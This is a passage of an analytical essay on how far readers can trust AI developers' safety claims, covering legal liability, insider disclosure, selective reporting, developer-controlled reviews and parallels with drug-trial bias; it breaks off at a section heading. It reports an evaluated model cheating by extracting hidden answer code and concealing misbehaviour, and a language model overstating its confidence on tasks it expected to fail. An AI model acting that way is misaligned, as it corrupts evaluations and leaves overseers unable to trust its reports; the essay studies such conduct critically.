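Part of *k* comes from the law. The most direct rule is in California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids these developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore still be liable for a false assurance that it sincerely believed, if believing it was unreasonable.

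The penalty is small. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer pays at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The section sets no penalty for smaller developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exemption.

SB 53 may do more by creating documents that could later contradict a false statement. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026)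 describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 bans false claims only about catastrophic risk and the safety framework, so it does not cover a false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers. State consumer-protection law is broader. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts, alleging that it broke these laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

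The eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI partly concerns safety assurances. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general as saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. Florida had already sued in June, alleging that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's office. OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect.

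These are allegations, and seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so they may also have political motives. The suits rest on harm to identifiable users, which a court can examine, but a false assurance about a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to testify.

Securities law covers what companies tell investors. The main US rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, bans untrue statements of material fact and misleading omissions in connection with buying or selling securities. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, are already publicly traded. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing its first public offering in June 2026 when several states subpoenaed it about user safety.

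US law protects opinions and forecasts more than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A legal safe harbour also covers listed companies' forecasts, but not those made in a first public offering. Duke University's *Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of slides on company disclosure, describes the penalty for lying as very high in filings that others can partly verify, and possibly much lower in earnings forecasts because of the safe harbour.

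Here is roughly how five statements by OpenAI and Anthropic would fare under such rules if someone challenged them.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Risk to the company if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks | Measured result | High, because test records would settle it |
| OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident | Conclusion from unpublished tests | Fairly high, because a court could demand the tests |
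| Alignment risk is "very low" | Opinion | Low, unless the company did not believe it or had no reasonable basis |
| Fable 5 is "made safe for general use" | Depends on what "safe" promises | Uncertain |
| Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Boast | Very low |

Broken promises are also hard to punish, since a company can sincerely intend to do something and later change its mind. SB 53 helps a little by penalising large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. But a developer may rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

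A company's lawyers will know that the easiest way to reduce legal risk is to replace a number with a vague description. A developer that gives a specific figure when it could have been vague takes on some extra legal risk, so readers should give the figure more weight.

### The chance of exposure

A company that weighs only money will avoid a deliberate falsehood if

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > gain from the falsehood

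If a false all-clear would bring in $1 billion and exposure would cost $20 billion, the chance of exposure has to be above 5%.

SB 53's fine is almost no deterrent by this measure. Even a company certain to pay $1 million for one violation would come out far ahead if it gained $1 billion, and the original $10 million would not have changed that. Consumer-protection suits can cost far more, though the sums vary widely. According to the article on the eight suits, the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, which is less than the gain in this example. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over child safety. A loss of that size would deter the falsehood if the chance of exposure were above 5.6%. However, the settlement covered much more than false statements, so it probably overstates the penalty for a single misleading assurance.

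For many companies the larger loss would be commercial, because customers and investors might leave. But exposure does not always lead to a loss. If a falsehood has a 25% chance of being exposed, and exposure has a 20% chance of leading customers or courts to impose the full $20 billion loss, the chance of that loss is only 5% and the company has no clear reason to be honest.

The chance that a false claim will be exposed varies greatly from claim to claim. If an outside tester with access to the model can rerun a test, a false result might have a 30% chance of coming out, which makes the expected loss $6 billion. For a claim about an unreleased model, based on records that only a few people have seen, the chance might be 1% and the expected loss $200 million. If lying would gain the company $1 billion, it would tell the truth in the first case and might lie in the second. So a reader should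 set *h* separately for each claim, even when the claims come from the same company, with a high value if somebody could easily expose a falsehood and a much lower one if nobody can check.

The public cannot check some claims that many people inside the company know to be true or false. Suppose each insider who knows that a claim is false has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, independently of the others. With fifty such insiders, the chance that at least one speaks is 64%. With five it is about 10%, and with two it is 4%, below the 5% threshold. Real insiders fear the same employer and share the same loyalties, so their decisions are not independent and the figure for fifty is too high. Still, a reader can often estimate how many people could contradict a claim. Hundreds of engineers may know whether a deployed filter works, but perhaps only a handful know why the company chose one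 threshold over another.

This reasoning applies only to falsehoods that somebody in the company recognises. If nobody ran the test that would have found the problem, there is nothing to leak.

Incidents can also expose false assurances. The Hugging Face break-in showed outsiders what OpenAI's agents could do in practice, without their having to rely on the company's word. But an incident often doesn't show that an earlier assurance was dishonest, because a company that rated a risk "low" can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen.

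*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how this excuse undermines honesty. It models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task and earns a fee whenever the user gives it the task. The user does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. If she expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. An agent that expected to fail could then claim confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty, so agents cannot all stay honest.

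They also put a language model in the agent's position, and it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. Such reporting destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating. About 71% of that loss could not be recovered, however well the user understood what the agent was doing, because the reports no longer contained the information. The experiment tested how a language model responds to such incentives, so it is only indirect evidence about companies. The point about lost information applies more widely, though, because a sceptical reader who avoids being misled by a company's inflated claims still cannot recover what a candid company would have told her.

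Competition might help. In Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, and each wants to be chosen. The expert tells the truth in the equilibrium that is best for the judge, because she has some information of her own and can catch a quack whose answer cannot be right.

Unlike the speakers in that model, each AI developer is the expert on its own product. Developers' claims concern different AI systems, so one company's honesty does not directly reveal another's exaggeration. The outlook is better where customers can run even a rough test on two rival systems, because they can then penalise the company whose claims fit the results badly.

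### Testimony from people who leave

Employees who resign can say things that current staff will not. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said publicly that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

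David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on its self-reports, because he wrote the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that those failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

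These quotations describe a way of working and don't identify any published test result as false, so they should lower a reader's confidence that the testing is thorough more than her confidence that the company reports its results faithfully. Robinson was well placed to judge both. Coxon worked on building models, so he could see how fast the companies were moving but not necessarily how they wrote their system cards.

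Departing employees have motives too. Someone who gives up a well-paid job may want to justify the decision, or may be starting a career in which public criticism of AI companies helps. Former staff who still own shares have the opposite incentive. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much these motives influence a particular person. Hubinger had not resigned, so he had no such decision to justify. Robinson also criticizes a process he helped to run, which reflects poorly on him and makes simple self-promotion a less convincing explanation.

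A resignation in protest is weak evidence that a large company is careless. If each of a careful company's 3,000 employees has a one in 3,000 chance of leaving in public protest in a given year, the chance of at least one such departure is 63%. At a careless company of the same size, where each employee is five times as likely to leave in protest, it is 99%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, no better than that of an all-clear from the company in the running example. A reader learns more from what the person knew, whether the account is specific enough to check, and whether colleagues with different interests confirm it.

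Silence from insiders is informative only if they are free to speak. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure. Even if the dismissals were justified, they give remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they reveal, including evidence that a public claim is wrong. SB 53 encourages disclosure by requiring developers to give staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents a clear notice of their rights every year, and to keep whistleblowers informed about the investigation of their reports (Morrison Foerster, 2025). However, the Assembly analysis records that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Contractors were close to a serious problem in at least one case, when Anthropic's biological-weapons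 filters failed to cover their conversations with its models.

### Credibility that a company can spend

A company with a reputation for honesty could lose it by lying, and this can deter falsehoods that no law would punish. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's actions. A speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even a speaker whose interests conflict with the listener's can benefit from doing this, because the listener will trust them later. At some point, that speaker can benefit from using the trust to get a lie believed.

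Suppose a company makes ten safety claims. Lying would gain it $10 million on each of the first nine and $1 billion on the tenth. Each lie has a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost the company $20 billion, so the expected loss is $400 million. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth nine times and lie the tenth time if the truth is unfavourable. An honest company will also tell the truth the first nine times, so a reader can't use those nine claims to tell which kind of company is making the tenth.

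Small accurate claims are still useful. Sobel's theory also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts. A company that expects to sell models for decades risks losing a great deal of future business if it lies. That deterrent weakens when the company expects one event to matter more than everything after it, such as a very large share offering or the release of a model that it believes will decide who leads the industry. If that model succeeds, the company may need its customers' trust much less.

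A good record should therefore raise *h* more if the company had more to gain by lying when it earned that record. When the company declares its most valuable model safe, nine truthful reports of minor flaws should raise *h* only a little, and far less than one earlier published result that put a billion dollars of sales at risk.

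## What silence and selective reporting reveal

A company can mislead people by leaving things out. Most of the penalties described so far apply to false statements, so a developer with a bad test result may do better to keep quiet about it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that this should not work on people who consider why a seller is silent.

### Why silence should be bad news

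Both economists assumed that a seller can withhold facts but not fake them, because buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, they can conclude that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six.

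Suppose five AI developers run the same safety test and score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average of the silent developers then falls to 40, so the one with 60 publishes. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 has no reason to publish, and customers can infer its low score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

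In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a buyer whose "extreme skepticism" leads them to assume that anything the seller withholds is as bad as it could be. The seller's best response is to disclose everything. In this theory, suspicion therefore produces candour, although people commonly fear that it discourages candour.

The argument covers only claims that someone can prove. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. The argument therefore applies to OpenAI's figure for refused jailbreaks, provided an auditor can rerun the test, but not to the company's boast about how aligned Astra is.

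### Why AI developers can stay silent

Grossman's seller loses nothing by disclosing, but an AI developer that publishes the details of a biological weapons test may help someone build a weapon or give away trade secrets. Suppose models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, readers value a silent company's model at the average for silent companies, and a company that discloses loses *c* on the same scale. If companies below a cut-off *x* stay silent, their average is *x*/2. A company at the cut-off does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so *x* − *c* = *x*/2, which makes the cut-off 2*c*. If *c* is 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent, and if it is 0.3, the bottom 60% do. At 0.5 or more, no company discloses and readers learn nothing from silence.

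Readers should therefore ask what harm disclosure would have done. Details of how a model performed on each step of making a virus could help an attacker, so a company's silence about them is only weak evidence of danger. It is more suspicious when the company doesn't say what score would have changed its mind, because a threshold usually gives an attacker little help.

Outsiders also often don't know whether the company has anything to disclose. Suppose a reader thinks a model is 70% likely to be safe, and the company runs a perfect test with probability *p* and publishes only good results. The company then stays silent with probability 1 − *p* if the model is safe, and always if it is unsafe. Silence should lower the reader's belief that the model is safe to 19% if *p* is 0.9, to 54% if *p* is 0.5, and only to 68% if *p* is 0.1. A company that might plausibly not have tested can hide a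 bad result, because outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that never tested. It also has a reason not to test. A safety framework that commits a developer to a particular test raises *p* and makes silence about the result much more damaging.

Finally, readers may not notice the silence or may think too little about it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

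Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The theory predicts that senders will hide at most the 1s and that receivers will treat every silence as a 1. If senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s, for example, the average hidden number is 1.33, but a receiver who ignores the sender's motive will guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

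Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected the others to do. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to guess more trustingly withheld more. Receivers made their mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Most people who read system cards are in the same position, because they seldom learn what a developer left out, whereas the developer can see how the public reacts to each release. Professional evaluators and rival companies are probably more suspicious than the players were, so the experiment is a better guide to how the general public interprets silence than to how specialists do.

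### One pass out of five

Even a suspicious reader needs some way to tell that a report is incomplete. Milgrom points out that his main result makes the very strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the most favourable ones.

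Suppose a safe model passes a given test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the company names one test in advance and reports a pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3, and the reader's belief rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Now suppose the company runs five such tests, whose errors are independent, and publishes one pass. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.17, so it too gives the company something to publish 83% of the time:

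likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup>) / (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 1.2

| Tests run | Likelihood ratio of one published pass | Belief, from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.71 |

This loss arises even though the company has accurately reported a real result, so it adds to any doubt about *h*, the chance of a faithful report. Drug companies benefit in the same way when they leave unfavourable trials unpublished.

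A reader who does not know how many tests the company ran has to average over the possibilities. If she thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.7. It rises to about 6 if the company publishes its best three results out of five and all three are passes, and to 243 if it publishes all five and all are passes. A ratio that large depends on the tests being independent, which tests of a single model rarely are.

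How the company chose what to publish matters as much as how many tests it ran. If the reader knows that the company ran five tests and publishes every pass, a single published pass means the model failed the other four. The ratio is then about 0.001, and she should be nearly certain that the model is unsafe.

A company can also run one test, score it in several ways and publish the score it prefers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said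 none was robust. A developer that wanted its model to look less dangerous could have published only the 11-hour figure and defended the choice on the grounds that it came from METR's standard method.

### What developers' test reports leave out

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used tests to argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities. He found that the models' results often looked strong and that the companies usually did not explain why those results indicated safety.

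OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. On three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts, and OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it did not say what result would have shown that they had reached that point. DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, two of which the earlier model had already beaten.

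Unlike in the five-test example, these companies published results that looked bad for them, but they left out the reasoning that connected those results to their conclusion. Stein-Perlman thinks explaining it "should be easy", and if he is right, the effort required is a poor excuse for the silence. More likely, the companies had no fixed threshold or had one they did not want to defend. Either explanation should lower a reader's confidence in the all-clear, but would not show that the models were dangerous.

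Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities make a model look safer, so a developer that makes little effort gets a more favourable result. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, it got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is. He also accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, though Meta's reasoning was wrong.

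Sometimes an earlier report shows that something is missing from a later one. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered a certain biology test valid for ruling out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it wrote that its models were below the threshold on that test but did not repeat the warning, so only a reader who remembered the earlier report could have noticed the omission.

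The companies' claims soon changed. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August four developers were saying their best models might have dangerous biological abilities but their safeguards were sufficient. He judged that Anthropic, and to a lesser degree OpenAI, had published decent evidence that their filters were robust against misuse. DeepMind's report said almost nothing about its safeguards, not even that it used filters to block dangerous answers. Elon Musk's company xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them.

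Anthropic published an outline of its filters, which suggests that DeepMind could have done the same with little downside. DeepMind's silence is therefore a worse sign than it would have been if every company had kept quiet, although DeepMind may simply have cared less about persuading outsiders.

Developers still make the newer kind of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as highly capable in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, and says that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Developers now give more numbers, but they still do not always say what score would change their conclusion, as Mowshowitz complained about Anthropic's biological category. A filter can pass every test and still not be running, so developers can now also omit whether their safeguards are on. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether some companies'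 protections were always on. Anthropic later found such a gap in its filtering of contractors' conversations.

### A review that OpenAI could have blocked

Outside reviews can be selective too if the developer controls what the reviewer publishes. METR said at the start of its summary on Sol that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. By METR's account, both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

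A developer's veto over publication does harm mainly by hiding unfavourable reviews. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and the developer blocks every unfavourable review. A published approval is still three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, because the veto does not make the reviewer any more likely to approve an unsafe model. If the public knows that a review took place and nothing appears, a reader who thought the model 70% likely to be safe should lower that to 25%. If she never hears of the review, she cannot make that correction. A developer could avoid this problem by announcing each review before anyone knows the result.

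A favourable review loses more of its value as evidence if the developer can influence its wording. If a developer could get one in five unfavourable reviews softened into approval, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2.1. The Sol summary shows little sign of such softening. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, and that Sol had concealed misbehaviour. A company that wanted a flattering review would probably have objected to those statements.

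METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. By that reasoning, Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's test with off-limits targets is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed an attack.

### Former staff who may not criticise

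Former employees' silence could be valuable evidence, because they know a great deal about the company and no longer depend on it for a salary. Suppose twenty former employees would each speak out with probability 10% if the company were hiding a serious problem, and 1% if it were not. If they decide independently, all twenty stay silent 12% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. Their silence is therefore about 6.7 times as likely if the company is not hiding a serious problem, which is enough to raise a reader's belief that it is not from 70% to 94%.

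A *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract not to criticise an employer, removes most of that information. If it divides both chances by 20, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and her belief rises only to 0.72. Such agreements go further than confidentiality agreements because they can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had used such agreements. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that the exit documents forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. This secrecy made former staff's silence especially misleading, because a reader who did not know about the agreement would have treated the silence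 as worth 6.7 when it was worth 1.1.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Even if that is true, a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for agreements in which the promise not to criticise was mutual. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is still bound by one, so any particular person's silence from that period remains hard to interpret.

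Restrictions also make it harder to judge people who do speak. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. Because of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories had no more details or were unable to share them.

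Fear of losing a job can have a similar effect without any contract. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed have said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). However, the researchers have an interest in presenting the dismissals that way.

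In November 2026 Google DeepMind staff challenged contract clauses that restrict criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google has rewritten the contracts it offers new staff and maintains that it does not enforce the clauses against people who have left. The older contracts remain in dispute. Employees with older contracts who want to criticise Google after leaving therefore have to trust it not to enforce the clauses. Until Google formally releases them from the clauses, their silence should reassure readers less than that of colleagues who joined after the change.

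## How company-funded drug trials compare with independent evidence

Nobody can yet measure how often AI developers leave out or soften bad results, because outsiders seldom see all the results. Researchers can sometimes measure this for drug trials. Companies, universities and governments test the same drugs, so researchers can compare their reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, also receives each trial's plan before it starts and its results afterwards, even if no journal publishes them. Researchers can compare the journals with the FDA's files and count the results missing from the journals.

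### The same drugs under different sponsors

The widest comparison is a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

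The review has little evidence on harms, which matter most for a safety claim. Only four papers compared sponsored and other studies on harms. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might be about a third less likely to do so or nearly three times as likely.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether company trials were of lower quality. They found no difference in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Company trials were better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The usual checklist for a well-run trial therefore didn't detect the bias. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer ran a test properly could miss a similar bias.

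Company-funded trials may report better results because companies pay for trials of better drugs. The economist Tamar Oostrom accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), she gives the example of Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, and its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

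Oostrom analysed 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. When a drug's maker was involved, the drug's advantage over the trial's other treatments was larger by 49% of the average advantage. Its chance of being the trial's most effective treatment rose by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

Part of the 49% comes from rivalry, because a trial funded by Prozac's maker is not a neutral test of Effexor. Among company-funded trials alone, the effect was 83%. For drug pairs also tested in at least one trial without such funding, it was 39%. The 39% figure is the better guide to a discount, but it rests on fewer trials, because only 54 of the 509 had no involvement from a maker of the drugs.

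*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer study, covers 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly with others. Unlike Oostrom's, these figures don't come from comparing similar trials, and successful trials probably attract more citations. The figures show that favourable results are still very common, but they give little indication of how many are due to bias.

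### Trials that doctors never saw

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. The FDA had judged that 38 of the 74 trials in its files, or 51%, showed that the drug worked. In the journals, 94% of trials appeared to show this.

*In the Literature* (2009), an article in an American Medical Association ethics journal, reports that 37 of the 38 successful trials were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look successful, and only 3 were published as unsuccessful. The FDA had classed 12 of these 36 as questionable rather than negative, so some of the favourable articles may reflect honest disagreement with the FDA.

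Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that companies played a large part. Trials in which a drug did poorly were less likely to be published, and this pattern was much stronger when the drug's maker was involved.

In a 2022 follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 successful trials were published accurately. Of the 15 failed trials, 7 (47%) were published accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Six were never published. The other two were published together in one article that emphasised a favourable combined result, which depended on a different way of handling patients who had dropped out.

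The journals also overstated the benefit of the newer drugs by less. For the older drugs, the average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer ones, the figures were 0.29 and 0.24, and the gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Most of the remaining concealment involved one drug, vilazodone. It succeeded in two trials and failed in five, but journals published none of the failures, so a doctor reading them would have seen only the two successes. For two of the other drugs, journals reported every trial accurately.

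### Study 329

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. Twelve psychiatric centres in North America gave 275 depressed patients paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The trial's article, published in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

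*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the company's data using the plan the company had written in advance. It found no significant benefit from paroxetine on any measure in the plan. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The plan had treated a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful.

The 2001 article reported significant benefits on four measures that were not in the plan. The company said in its full trial report that it had added them before anyone knew which patients were taking which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document confirming this but never received one. The full report compared the groups on 28 measures. With the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug would appear to succeed on one or two of them by chance, and possibly on more, because measures of depression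 overlap.

The differences were more serious for harms. The reanalysis found suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 11 of 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of 87 on the placebo. The article had reported 5 and 1, mostly under the label "emotional lability", while the company's full report had 7 and 1. The article also grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness. Headaches and dizziness made up 77% of that category for the placebo but 47% for paroxetine, so the grouping hid much of the difference in psychiatric harm.

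Le Noury and colleagues also had to make judgements, and other researchers might classify a few of the suicidal events differently. They checked the original case forms of only 93 patients, and they acknowledge that doubts about the article had brought some of them together. But the company's own report had recorded serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on the placebo, so the warning did not depend on their judgements.

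This took years to come out. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents released in litigation showed that a medical communications firm had drafted the article and GSK had sent it to doctors. The article's authors deny that it was ghostwritten.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle claims about several drugs and to plead guilty to, among other things, misleading labelling of Paxil for patients under 18. In *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that GSK withheld two other trials in which Paxil had failed in young people. The department noted that the settled claims were only allegations, except where covered by the guilty pleas. GSK later maintained that the article reflected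 its authors' "honestly-held views".

The journal attached a warning to the article in September 2025, 24 years after publishing it. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports that a judge has since dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction.

Study 329 is an extreme case, but journal articles about other trials have also left out serious harms. Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The trial summaries included 151 deaths and 15 suicides, and the journal articles omitted 94 of the deaths and 8 of the suicides.

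### Where the bias enters

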